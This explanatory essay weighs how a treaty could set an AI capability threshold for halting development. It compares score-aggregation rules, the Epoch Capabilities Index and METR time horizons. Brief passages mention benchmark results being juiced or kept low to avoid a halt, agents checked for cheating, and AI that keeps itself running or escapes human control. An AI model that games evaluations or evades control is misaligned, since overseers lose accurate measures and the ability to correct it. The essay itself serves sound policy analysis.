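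CHC theory does limit how far anyone can manipulate the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, points out that the domains come from earlier research, so a system cannot pass by excelling at a convenient few. It also treats how the tests are adapted and weighted, and how results are certified, as later choices that need to be disclosed. Negotiators could adopt the list of domains fairly safely, but they would still have to settle those later choices.

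Tools make the score harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. A model with no long-term memory can reread a huge transcript each time, and one that gets facts wrong can search the web. They consider these workarounds inefficient and unreliable for work that lasts weeks, so they switch off outside tools for the memory tests. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they agree that looking up a historical date doesn't test memory.

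Switching tools off makes sense when diagnosing a system's weaknesses but could be a serious mistake when deciding whether to halt development. The American system in the earlier example loses track of a three-month project. Suppose its developer adds a searchable diary and the system now finishes the project. With the diary switched off, it would probably still score zero for long-term storage, even though a rival government would have good reason to worry. Inspectors should run the tests with and without tools and use the higher score.

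Many of the benchmarks are public, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on similar questions. They recommend rewording questions or writing new ones, and they keep two sets of Raven's matrices private. Replacing questions is easier because their definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. But each new set must be tested on people before anyone can say that it is as hard as the old one.

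Under a halt, a company that wanted to keep working would want a low score, so accidental leaks would mostly cause false alarms.

### Danger without a human profile

Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer their score as a measure of danger. They list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, attack power grids, keep itself running indefinitely, or carry out all of AI research without people. They expect the last kind to allow rapid gains and perhaps lead to superintelligence.

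They also compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest parts. If the comparison holds, a system with large gaps would struggle to do any of these things, and a low score would be reassuring. It may hold for memory, since months of research are hard for a system that forgets each day's work. It is much less convincing for hearing, because AI research is mostly text and code.

GPT-5's score falls to 47% without its points for seeing and hearing. A text-only successor could be far better at designing AI and still score 47%, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and writing. A threshold low enough to stop that successor would also stop GPT-5.

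## Combining uneven scores into one verdict

Adding up ten domain scores is one way to reach a verdict on an AI system, but systems in late 2026 perform so unevenly across domains that another method can reverse the verdict. A treaty therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns scores in many areas into one number or a yes-or-no answer.

### The profile in late 2026

AI's most striking strength is mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took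 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check.

The same model still fails at most ordinary freelance jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid projects at least as well as a professional. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

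Kelly and colleagues tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and to pass a group on a stricter measure, a model must answer all four variants correctly four times each. The same five models passed 86% of the groups on average. Across all 18 models tested, about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images.

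People might score lower than 86% on the same test. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each group to four people, who answered 90.8% correctly. If each answer were independent, someone with a 90.8% chance of being right would get all 16 right only 21% of the time (0.908^16). The true figure is probably much higher, since a person who understands a question once will usually get it right again, but nobody has measured it. A treaty that required 16 correct answers from a machine and one from a person could exempt systems that are already more reliable than people. The test also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because its designers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong.

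Physical tasks show the widest spread. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each language model controlled a simulated robot and had ten scored attempts at each of ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

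### Four rules

Suppose inspectors have scores s₁ to sₙ in n domains, each between 0 and 100. They could combine them in four simple ways:

- Arithmetic mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- Geometric mean: (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)
- Minimum: the lowest of the n scores
- Share passed: the number of domains that reach a pass mark, divided by n

The table applies them to four invented systems, with a pass mark of 65 in each domain for the last column.

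| Scores in ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Nine at 100, one at 1 | 90.1 | 63.1 | 1 | 90% |
| Six at 100, four at 40 | 76 | 69.3 | 40 | 60% |
| All ten at 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 0% |

If a treaty halts development at a combined score of 62, each of these systems triggers a halt under some rules but not others. The last system triggers one under the first three rules, although it has not passed any domain.

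In the earlier dispute over the American system that proves theorems but cannot manage a three-month project, the Chinese delegation is in effect averaging the scores and the Americans are taking the minimum. The Americans' rule is easy to exploit because removing one of ten abilities takes the minimum to zero. The same removal also takes the geometric mean to zero, but it lowers the arithmetic mean by at most 10 points. The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. It jumps from 0 to 63 when the weakest score in the table rises from 0 to 1, which could be one lucky answer in a hundred.

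The rules agree more when no score is close to zero. Anthropic's table gives percentages for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 on eleven benchmarks, including coding, robotics, chart reading and freelance work. Combining them gives:

| Rule | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 49 | 67 |
| Geometric mean | 45 | 65 |
| Minimum | 18 | 41 |
| Share of benchmarks at 50% or more | 55% | 82% |

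Both models score lowest on the Remote Labor Index. These figures help compare the two models, but they don't show how close either is to human ability, because a score of 50% is superhuman on some benchmarks and poor on others. Inspectors would first have to convert each score to a human percentile, which requires the reference groups discussed earlier.

### How far strengths may offset weaknesses

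An arithmetic mean lets a strength fully make up for a weakness, and a minimum doesn't let it help at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (October 2025) puts both on one scale with a formula called the generalised mean:

AGIₚ = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much strengths count. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, at p = −1. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The paper averages the results over every p from −1 to 1 and treats this average as the measure of coherence.

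The paper applies the formula to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5, using their original total of 58% for GPT-5.

| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 looks more than halfway to AGI by the first measure and less than a quarter of the way by the last. The main reason for the difference is its score of zero for storing long-term memories.

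That zero also makes GPT-5's true geometric mean 0%, because the ten scores are multiplied together. The paper gets 16% because it replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks to keep the formula working. If it had used 1% of full marks instead, the geometric mean would be 39% and the final score 36% rather than 24%. Few memory tests could distinguish a score of 0% from 1%, so negotiators would have to agree on the replacement value without a measurement to guide them.

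The paper defends its lower scores partly by their resemblance to results on hard reasoning tests. For example, two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, which is closer to the paper's 24% for GPT-5 than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no reason a percentage of puzzles solved should equal a percentage of general intelligence.

A better argument is that abilities depend on one another, which an average hides. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point by comparing a mind to an engine. But a rule that accounts for this dependence can give very little warning. They imagine a successor to GPT-5 that raises the memory storage score from 0% to 30% and changes nothing else. Its arithmetic mean rises from 58% to 61%, while its coherence score, by their formula, rises from 24% to about 55%. A halt triggered at a coherence score of 50% would therefore seem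 far off until a single improvement in memory took a new model past it.

Inspectors would also have to choose a rule for combining the scores within each domain. GPT-5's 60% for hearing is a weighted average of full marks for recognising speech, partial credit for voices, and zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and the sounds within words. The unweighted average is 33%, and the unweighted geometric mean is close to zero. Using the geometric mean also lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 5%, because of a single zero for adapting to changing rules.

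Even a strict rule penalises only the gaps that someone has decided to test. The paper also applies its measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67%. None of these benchmarks tests whether a system remembers anything between sessions. The paper warns that such a score doesn't measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

### "Most domains" depends on the list

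Counting the domains a system passes seems to avoid these problems, and it fits wording such as "most domains", which the Sanders–Casar bill reportedly uses. But the result depends on how the drafters divide cognitive work into domains.

The way a list divides abilities into domains can change the verdict on a system even if its abilities stay the same. Suppose a rule covers any system that passes most of ten domains, and one system passes six. Its developer persuades the drafters that two of the failed domains, say social skills and long-term planning, are too broad and should each be split into four. The list now has 16 domains. If the system fails all eight new ones, it passes 6 of 16, or 38%, and is no longer covered. If a rival instead persuaded the drafters to split two of the passed domains, and the system passed all eight new ones, it would pass 12 of 16, or 75%.

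The method of averaging can also change the verdict. Kelly and colleagues sort their 136 groups of questions into four categories, and 51 of the groups test vision. On the strict measure of consistency, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 49.7% if every group counts equally and about 54% if the four categories count equally, because the second method gives less weight to its poor vision. A treaty with a threshold of 50% would permit the model under the first method and stop it under the second. For Claude Fable 5.2, whose abilities are more even, the two figures are 73.7% and 75.8%.

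Fixed weights remove part of the problem. If each of the original ten domains is worth 10% and its parts share that 10%, splitting a failed domain into four failed parts leaves the system's score at 60%. But the two sides still have to agree on the original ten domains.

Weighting the domains doesn't help when the verdict depends on the lowest score, because every added domain is another chance to fail. A system with an independent 95% chance of passing each domain has a 60% chance of passing all of 10, but only a 0.6% chance of passing all of 100. With a long enough list, nearly every human would fail too. Anyone who wants to use the lowest score therefore has to keep the list short and justify each domain on it.

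Statisticians could use factor analysis to group abilities based on test scores. The *ADELE technical blog* argues against relying on this for AI and for defining a moderate set of basic abilities in advance, as a 2026 *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues does. Advance definitions suit a treaty better, since groups drawn from test scores could change whenever new models were added to the data. Delegations would bargain over the definitions, and would probably agree more easily before they knew which list favoured their own companies.

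### One ability inferred from many benchmarks

A composite index avoids a list of domains. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, even though few models have been tested on all of them.

The method comes from school testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. If model A beats model B on an easy benchmark, and B has also taken a hard one that A has not, the overlap helps to place both models and both benchmarks on the same scale. The current formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

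expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit estimates all three quantities at once from the published scores. Epoch AI then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

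Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Index value | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models well around an index score of 145 but hardly distinguishes 160 from 170, so the index constantly needs harder tests. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the useful life of a benchmark at one to three years. A treaty could easily outlast several sets of tests, and an index that links old tests to new ones would let the treaty's threshold stay at the same value.

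There is reasonable evidence that a single number captures much of what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at others. But much of this correlation could reflect newer models being better at everything, as with Krakauer's similar result.

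A published index would also make decisions easier to challenge. Reviewing Anthropic's own risk assessments in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but he wants to know what higher number would have led to a different decision. A rule such as "halt at 170" would at least specify that number.

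But the index has serious faults as a trigger. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that highly specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their field. The hypothetical system described earlier, with superhuman skill in hacking, virology and AI design, could get an unremarkable score because the formula assumes one underlying ability and treats exceptional results in a few areas as noise.

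A system far ahead of its rivals might get no combined score. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes reveal little about how capable it is. A model that scored 97% on every benchmark would be excluded until harder benchmarks were available. This policy is sensible for researchers, but it would leave inspectors without a verdict on the system they were most worried about.

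The numbers are also hard to interpret. The scale has no maximum and no human reference point, although inspectors could add one by giving people the same tests. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Negotiators who agreed to stop "20 points above GPT-5" would not know how much more capable than GPT-5 a system at that threshold would be.

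The value is also inexact. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model and recalculates the index as new results arrive, so a model's value can change after its developer has finished the model. Suppose the treaty line is 165 and a model's estimate is 163, with an interval from 160 to 167. The model's owner will cite the estimate, and a rival will cite the top of the interval. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) discusses a METR chart of a related index on which Anthropic's models gain about 29 points a year. At that pace, a seven-point interval covers about three months of progress. dprkay also redrew the chart with different sets of models and got noticeably different trends.

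The treaty could reduce some of these problems by freezing the formula and the list of benchmarks, judging models by the top of the interval, and sending any model with too few usable scores straight to inspectors. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the work "just an early attempt", so even with these rules the index would be safer as a reason to start an inspection than as the sole reason to shut down a laboratory.

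### Whether gaps keep a system safe

The choice between these rules depends on whether a system with a serious weakness can still be dangerous. People who favour a weakest-link rule think it usually can't, because escaping human control takes several abilities at once. On this view, averaging produces false alarms because a very high score in mathematics can push a system over the threshold even if it could not organise a takeover.

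The other view is that a weakness matters only if nobody can work around it. In robotics tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. A test of joint control alone would not have measured what the model and controller could do together. *Robot-Use Agents* argues that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot as they now use software, though slow responses and poor reliability still limit them.

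Written files can also partly substitute for long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero. In the Artificial Analysis experiment, each model practised a task five times, then started every scored attempt afresh with only the notes and code it had written.

One AI system can fill another's gaps only if their weaknesses differ. On Kelly and colleagues' vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 90% on the strict measure and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 62%, so Fable could usefully pass its pictures to Astra. But models often fail on the same questions. For example, 15 of the 18 models failed one spatial puzzle, although they did much better on three close variants of it. Repeating a question also does little to help the best model, Astra. With four tries, its chance of at least one correct answer rises only from 97.8% to 97.9%, because it keeps getting the same few questions wrong.

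People are better partners for a model because they make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types of question. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weakest. The test's designers had selected questions that models fail, which may exaggerate the contrast. Still, having an office worker check a model's reading of an image is clearly a cheap remedy for this weakness.

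Gaps can also close quickly without any help. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, and its score on a robot simulation rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports no measurable progress on precision tasks for a year, and then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds of success in three months. A rise that large turns a 10% chance into a 70% one. Some of these gains come as side effects. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) reports that OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's skill at using computers and making 3D models, and a week later an employee had it painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

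The second view needs a limit. Otherwise it would count almost any tool as a general intelligence, even a pocket calculator, since a team of accountants with a calculator can do everything accountants do. Inspectors could compare what a team achieves with the system and without it. If the system lets five engineers finish a year's work in a month, its strengths matter whatever it cannot do alone, but its gaps should count if the engineers do nearly all the work either way.

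How much protection a gap in a system's abilities offers also depends on who fills it and which danger the treaty is meant to prevent. If the system needs people to carry out tasks for it, they may notice what it is doing and refuse, which offers some protection against loss of control. The gap offers much less protection against a race to superintelligence, because a company's own researchers will willingly supply whatever the system lacks. METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. But according to Mowshowitz, METR also estimated that AI was already speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. A weakest-link rule would count only the first finding, but the second would give Scher and colleagues more reason to worry.

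## Using the length of tasks an agent can finish as the trigger

Another way to reduce a system's abilities to one number is to measure the length of the tasks it can finish. METR measures a test task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A treaty could, for example, require a halt once any system's horizon passed 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

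This measure suits the dispute over the American system quite well. The Americans said their system couldn't be smarter than humans because it lost track of a three-month project, which is about 500 hours of work. The two delegations could argue about how many hours of work the system can handle instead of what "smarter" means. The scale also has no maximum, unlike the AGI score, which stops at 100%.

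Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart of rising time horizons with helping to start the campaign for an AI slowdown, and name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Sanders among the advocates. But Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its limits in training compute rather than time horizons, and the Sanders–Casar definition compares systems with human performance. Anyone drafting a trigger based on time horizons would have to turn a research method into a legal test.

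### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has revised it several times since. The method has five steps.

1. Collect tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The set that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks.
2. Time people on them. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth fails, the task's length is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours.
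3. Run the agent. METR gives the model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task, with limits on time and on tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). Reviewers then check whether it cheated.
4. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. Read off the length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

METR times skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They know the field but not the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

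A horizon of 160 hours means that an agent can finish tasks that take people 160 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A treaty that banned "AI that can work alone for a month" would instead limit the agent's own working time, and a developer could comply by making its system faster.

To count as long, a task also has to be hard to divide. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or AI systems could divide them among themselves. By the same reasoning, translating a long manual might take one person a month but not count as a month-long task. Claude Fable 5.2's computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder case, because a government seeking a halt could cite it as years of human work. But even if the proof counted as a single task, one success wouldn't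 establish a time horizon, which depends on how often a system succeeds across many tasks.

### From the 50% horizon to the 80% one

The equation for the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is the slope, meaning how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

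h₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1 and the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving for t gives

h₈₀ = h₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/β)

With a slope of 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for any success rate, which can also be used to calculate a model's slope from a pair of its published horizons. The table shows the slopes calculated this way for three models. The horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are METR figures quoted in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and LessWrong user tdo (2025) reports METR's figures for the other two in *tdko's Shortform*.

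| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as share of 50% | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 36% | 0.95 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% | 0.56 |

At a 50% success rate, o3 was well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but at 80% it was no better. The comparison is rough because METR recalculated the Claude figures later than the others, but it shows that the success rate a treaty specifies could determine whether a new model counts as progress.

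*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the possibility that agents fail at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms decay. If they did, the slope would matter less, because the 80% horizon would always be 32% of the 50% horizon. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close to that figure.

A trigger that requires 80% success fires later than one that requires 50%, so it is less cautious. Even 50% may be too high for some dangers. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that for a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero could be transformative. A laboratory can run an agent many times and keep the attempt that worked.

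If a system has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.7, the formula predicts that it will finish about 14% of 160-hour tasks. Five independent attempts at each task would raise that to about 53%. In practice, repeated attempts help much less, as they did on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an AI system either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every one, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks and never solved another third.

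A 50% success rate is probably the best choice for a halt trigger among the rates METR could measure well. It gives earlier warning than 80%, and a 99% horizon would be much harder to estimate because METR would need many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

### The record and its uncertainty

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

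Growth has also sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly threefold growth each year. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated tenfold growth using the January 2026 task set.

METR had to keep adding tasks to measure these gains. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The best models soon neared the limit of that set too. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and by November it had added much longer tasks. The 27-hour figure and the one-hour figure from March 2025 therefore come from different tests. Taken alone, they imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months, slightly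 longer than METR's estimate.

A single measurement can be very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, which is 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent pace.

Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but the result still changed Cotra's expectations. In January Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March this seemed far too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to the January forecast, but the tasks had changed, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

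That interval doesn't include every source of error. METR treats each human completion time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than usual by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

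The growth rate is more reliable. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes all the horizons twice as long leaves their doubling time unchanged. This helps forecasters more than treaty inspectors, who have to decide whether a particular system is above the threshold.

### A trigger at 160 hours

The time until a horizon reaches 160 hours is

time = doubling time × log₂(160 / current horizon)

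Reaching the line from 27 hours takes 2.57 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a system would cross it in about nine months, around August 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would cross in 18 months, around May 2028. The table shows how these dates change if the 27-hour figure is wrong by a factor of two.

| Actual horizon now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
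|---|---|---|
| 13.5 hours | 12.8 months | 25 months |
| 27 hours | 9.2 months | 18 months |
| 54 hours | 5.6 months | 11 months |

If the measured horizon is off by a factor of two, the date of the halt shifts by one doubling time. If inspectors consistently measure half the true horizon, a 160-hour trigger will fire 3.6 months late at the faster rate, when the best system can already finish 320-hour tasks. They could compensate by lowering the threshold to 80 hours, but if their measurements were correct, the halt would come 3.6 months early.

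Requiring 80% success would move the date much further. With a slope of 0.7, a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about seven hours. Reaching 160 hours would then take about 16 months at the faster rate instead of nine.

All these dates assume that each doubling of task length remains equally difficult. METR's results already contain an exception. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If tasks between 27 and 160 hours are similarly hard, one new model could cross the whole range. If they become harder much faster than their length suggests, the trigger could fire years later than expected.

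The choice of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, also needs justification. A month is a convenient unit for people, and no experiment has shown that a system becomes dangerous when it can do a month's work. Kwa and colleagues used month-long tasks to illustrate their forecast that AI would be able to automate many such software tasks within five years.

### Software and other work

One objection is that the tasks cover too little to show general ability. A system might finish programming tasks that take a person a month and still be unable to run a hospital ward or negotiate a contract. METR expects the length of tasks an agent can finish to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

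For supporters of a halt who mainly fear that AI will automate AI research, METR's tasks are much more relevant than an exam covering every human skill, because that research consists largely of programming and running experiments. Someone more worried about political manipulation or biological weapons would learn much less from them. On this reading, a long time horizon is a precursor to superintelligence by one route, and calling it a measure of general intelligence would invite unnecessary arguments.

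Even within AI research, the tasks favour work that a program can check. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A system could therefore pass 160 hours on checkable tasks while people still had to choose what to research. This would be a false alarm under a treaty meant only to prevent the full automation of AI research, but perhaps not under one meant to prevent AI progress from speeding up.

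Negotiators could try to measure a separate horizon for each kind of work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found that horizons grew similarly from very different starting points. But the method works only where longer tasks are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little connection between how long a video-understanding task takes people and whether AI succeeds at it, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a wide range of jobs.

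A weak connection between task length and success makes the time horizon unstable. Suppose a new model's success rate on tasks of a certain length rises from 50% to 60%. This raises the log-odds by 0.41, which multiplies the horizon by 1.5 if the slope is 0.7, but by 4 if the slope is 0.2. A treaty should therefore use a time horizon only for kinds of work with a reasonably steep slope.

Ordinary work is also messier than the tests, because it involves other people, unclear instructions and results that nobody can check automatically. METR says that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

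Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, the writer Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also compares a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours with a figure for OpenAI of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times smaller.

Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly by METR, so they may exaggerate the gap. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make AI look worse than it is. But even the seven-hour estimate above is about 35 times as long as 12 minutes. At 3.6 months per doubling, a system would take nearly three years (9.6 doublings) to get from 12 minutes to 160 hours, compared with 16 months from seven hours.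 Naam thinks horizons on real work are growing more slowly than that, which would delay the trigger further.

The choice of tasks could therefore move the halt by more than a year. Real work is a better guide to AI's effect on an economy, but clean tasks give earlier warning for a halt, and a Chinese and an American inspector can run the same scoring program and get the same answer. Clean tasks also cause more false alarms, since a system might never do as well outside the test as in it.

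### Building tests that take a month

METR had no usable measurement of how long humans take on 29% of the 228 tasks, so it used expert estimates instead, more often for the long tasks, according to Cotra. A treaty threshold of 160 hours would require many tasks of about that length. Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to extend the method beyond the roughly 30 hours that the existing tasks cover.

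How many tasks would be enough? If each of n tasks near the line gives one independent result and the slope is known, the standard error of the horizon, measured in doublings, is about

2 / (β√n)

METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in January. With that many tasks and a slope of 0.7, the standard error is 0.51 doublings, so the 95% range runs from half the true horizon to twice it. With 100 tasks, the range narrows to a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, or two months of progress at the recent rate. Running the agent more often on the same tasks would help much less, because it usually gets the same result on a task each time.

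Timing people on long tasks would be expensive for a research group. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million. At the same hourly rate, timing two people on each of 100 tasks of 160 hours would cost over $10 million. The United States and China could easily afford this, so the lack of long tasks is a weaker objection to a treaty than to METR's own research.

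Money wouldn't remove the delay, however. Each person would need four weeks of full-time work to finish one task, and inspectors would also want some tasks of 320 or 640 hours to see how success changes above the threshold. A 640-hour task takes four months, which is longer than the current doubling time. The two governments would have to start preparing the tests well before any system came close to the threshold.

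*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long tasks take people without timing people on each one. It infers a task's difficulty from AI models' results, then converts that difficulty into hours using tasks with known human times. This could help METR cover many more benchmarks. Using it in a treaty is riskier, because the estimated human times would depend partly on the performance of the models the treaty restricts. If models suddenly became good at a certain kind of task, the method could give those tasks shorter human times even though people still took just as long.

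### What a treaty would have to fix

A trigger defined only as "METR's time horizon" would let METR, an American non-profit, move the threshold by revising its tasks or statistics. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published horizons. Researchers should correct such mistakes, but a government could already have closed a laboratory because of a figure that turned out, once corrected, to be below the threshold.

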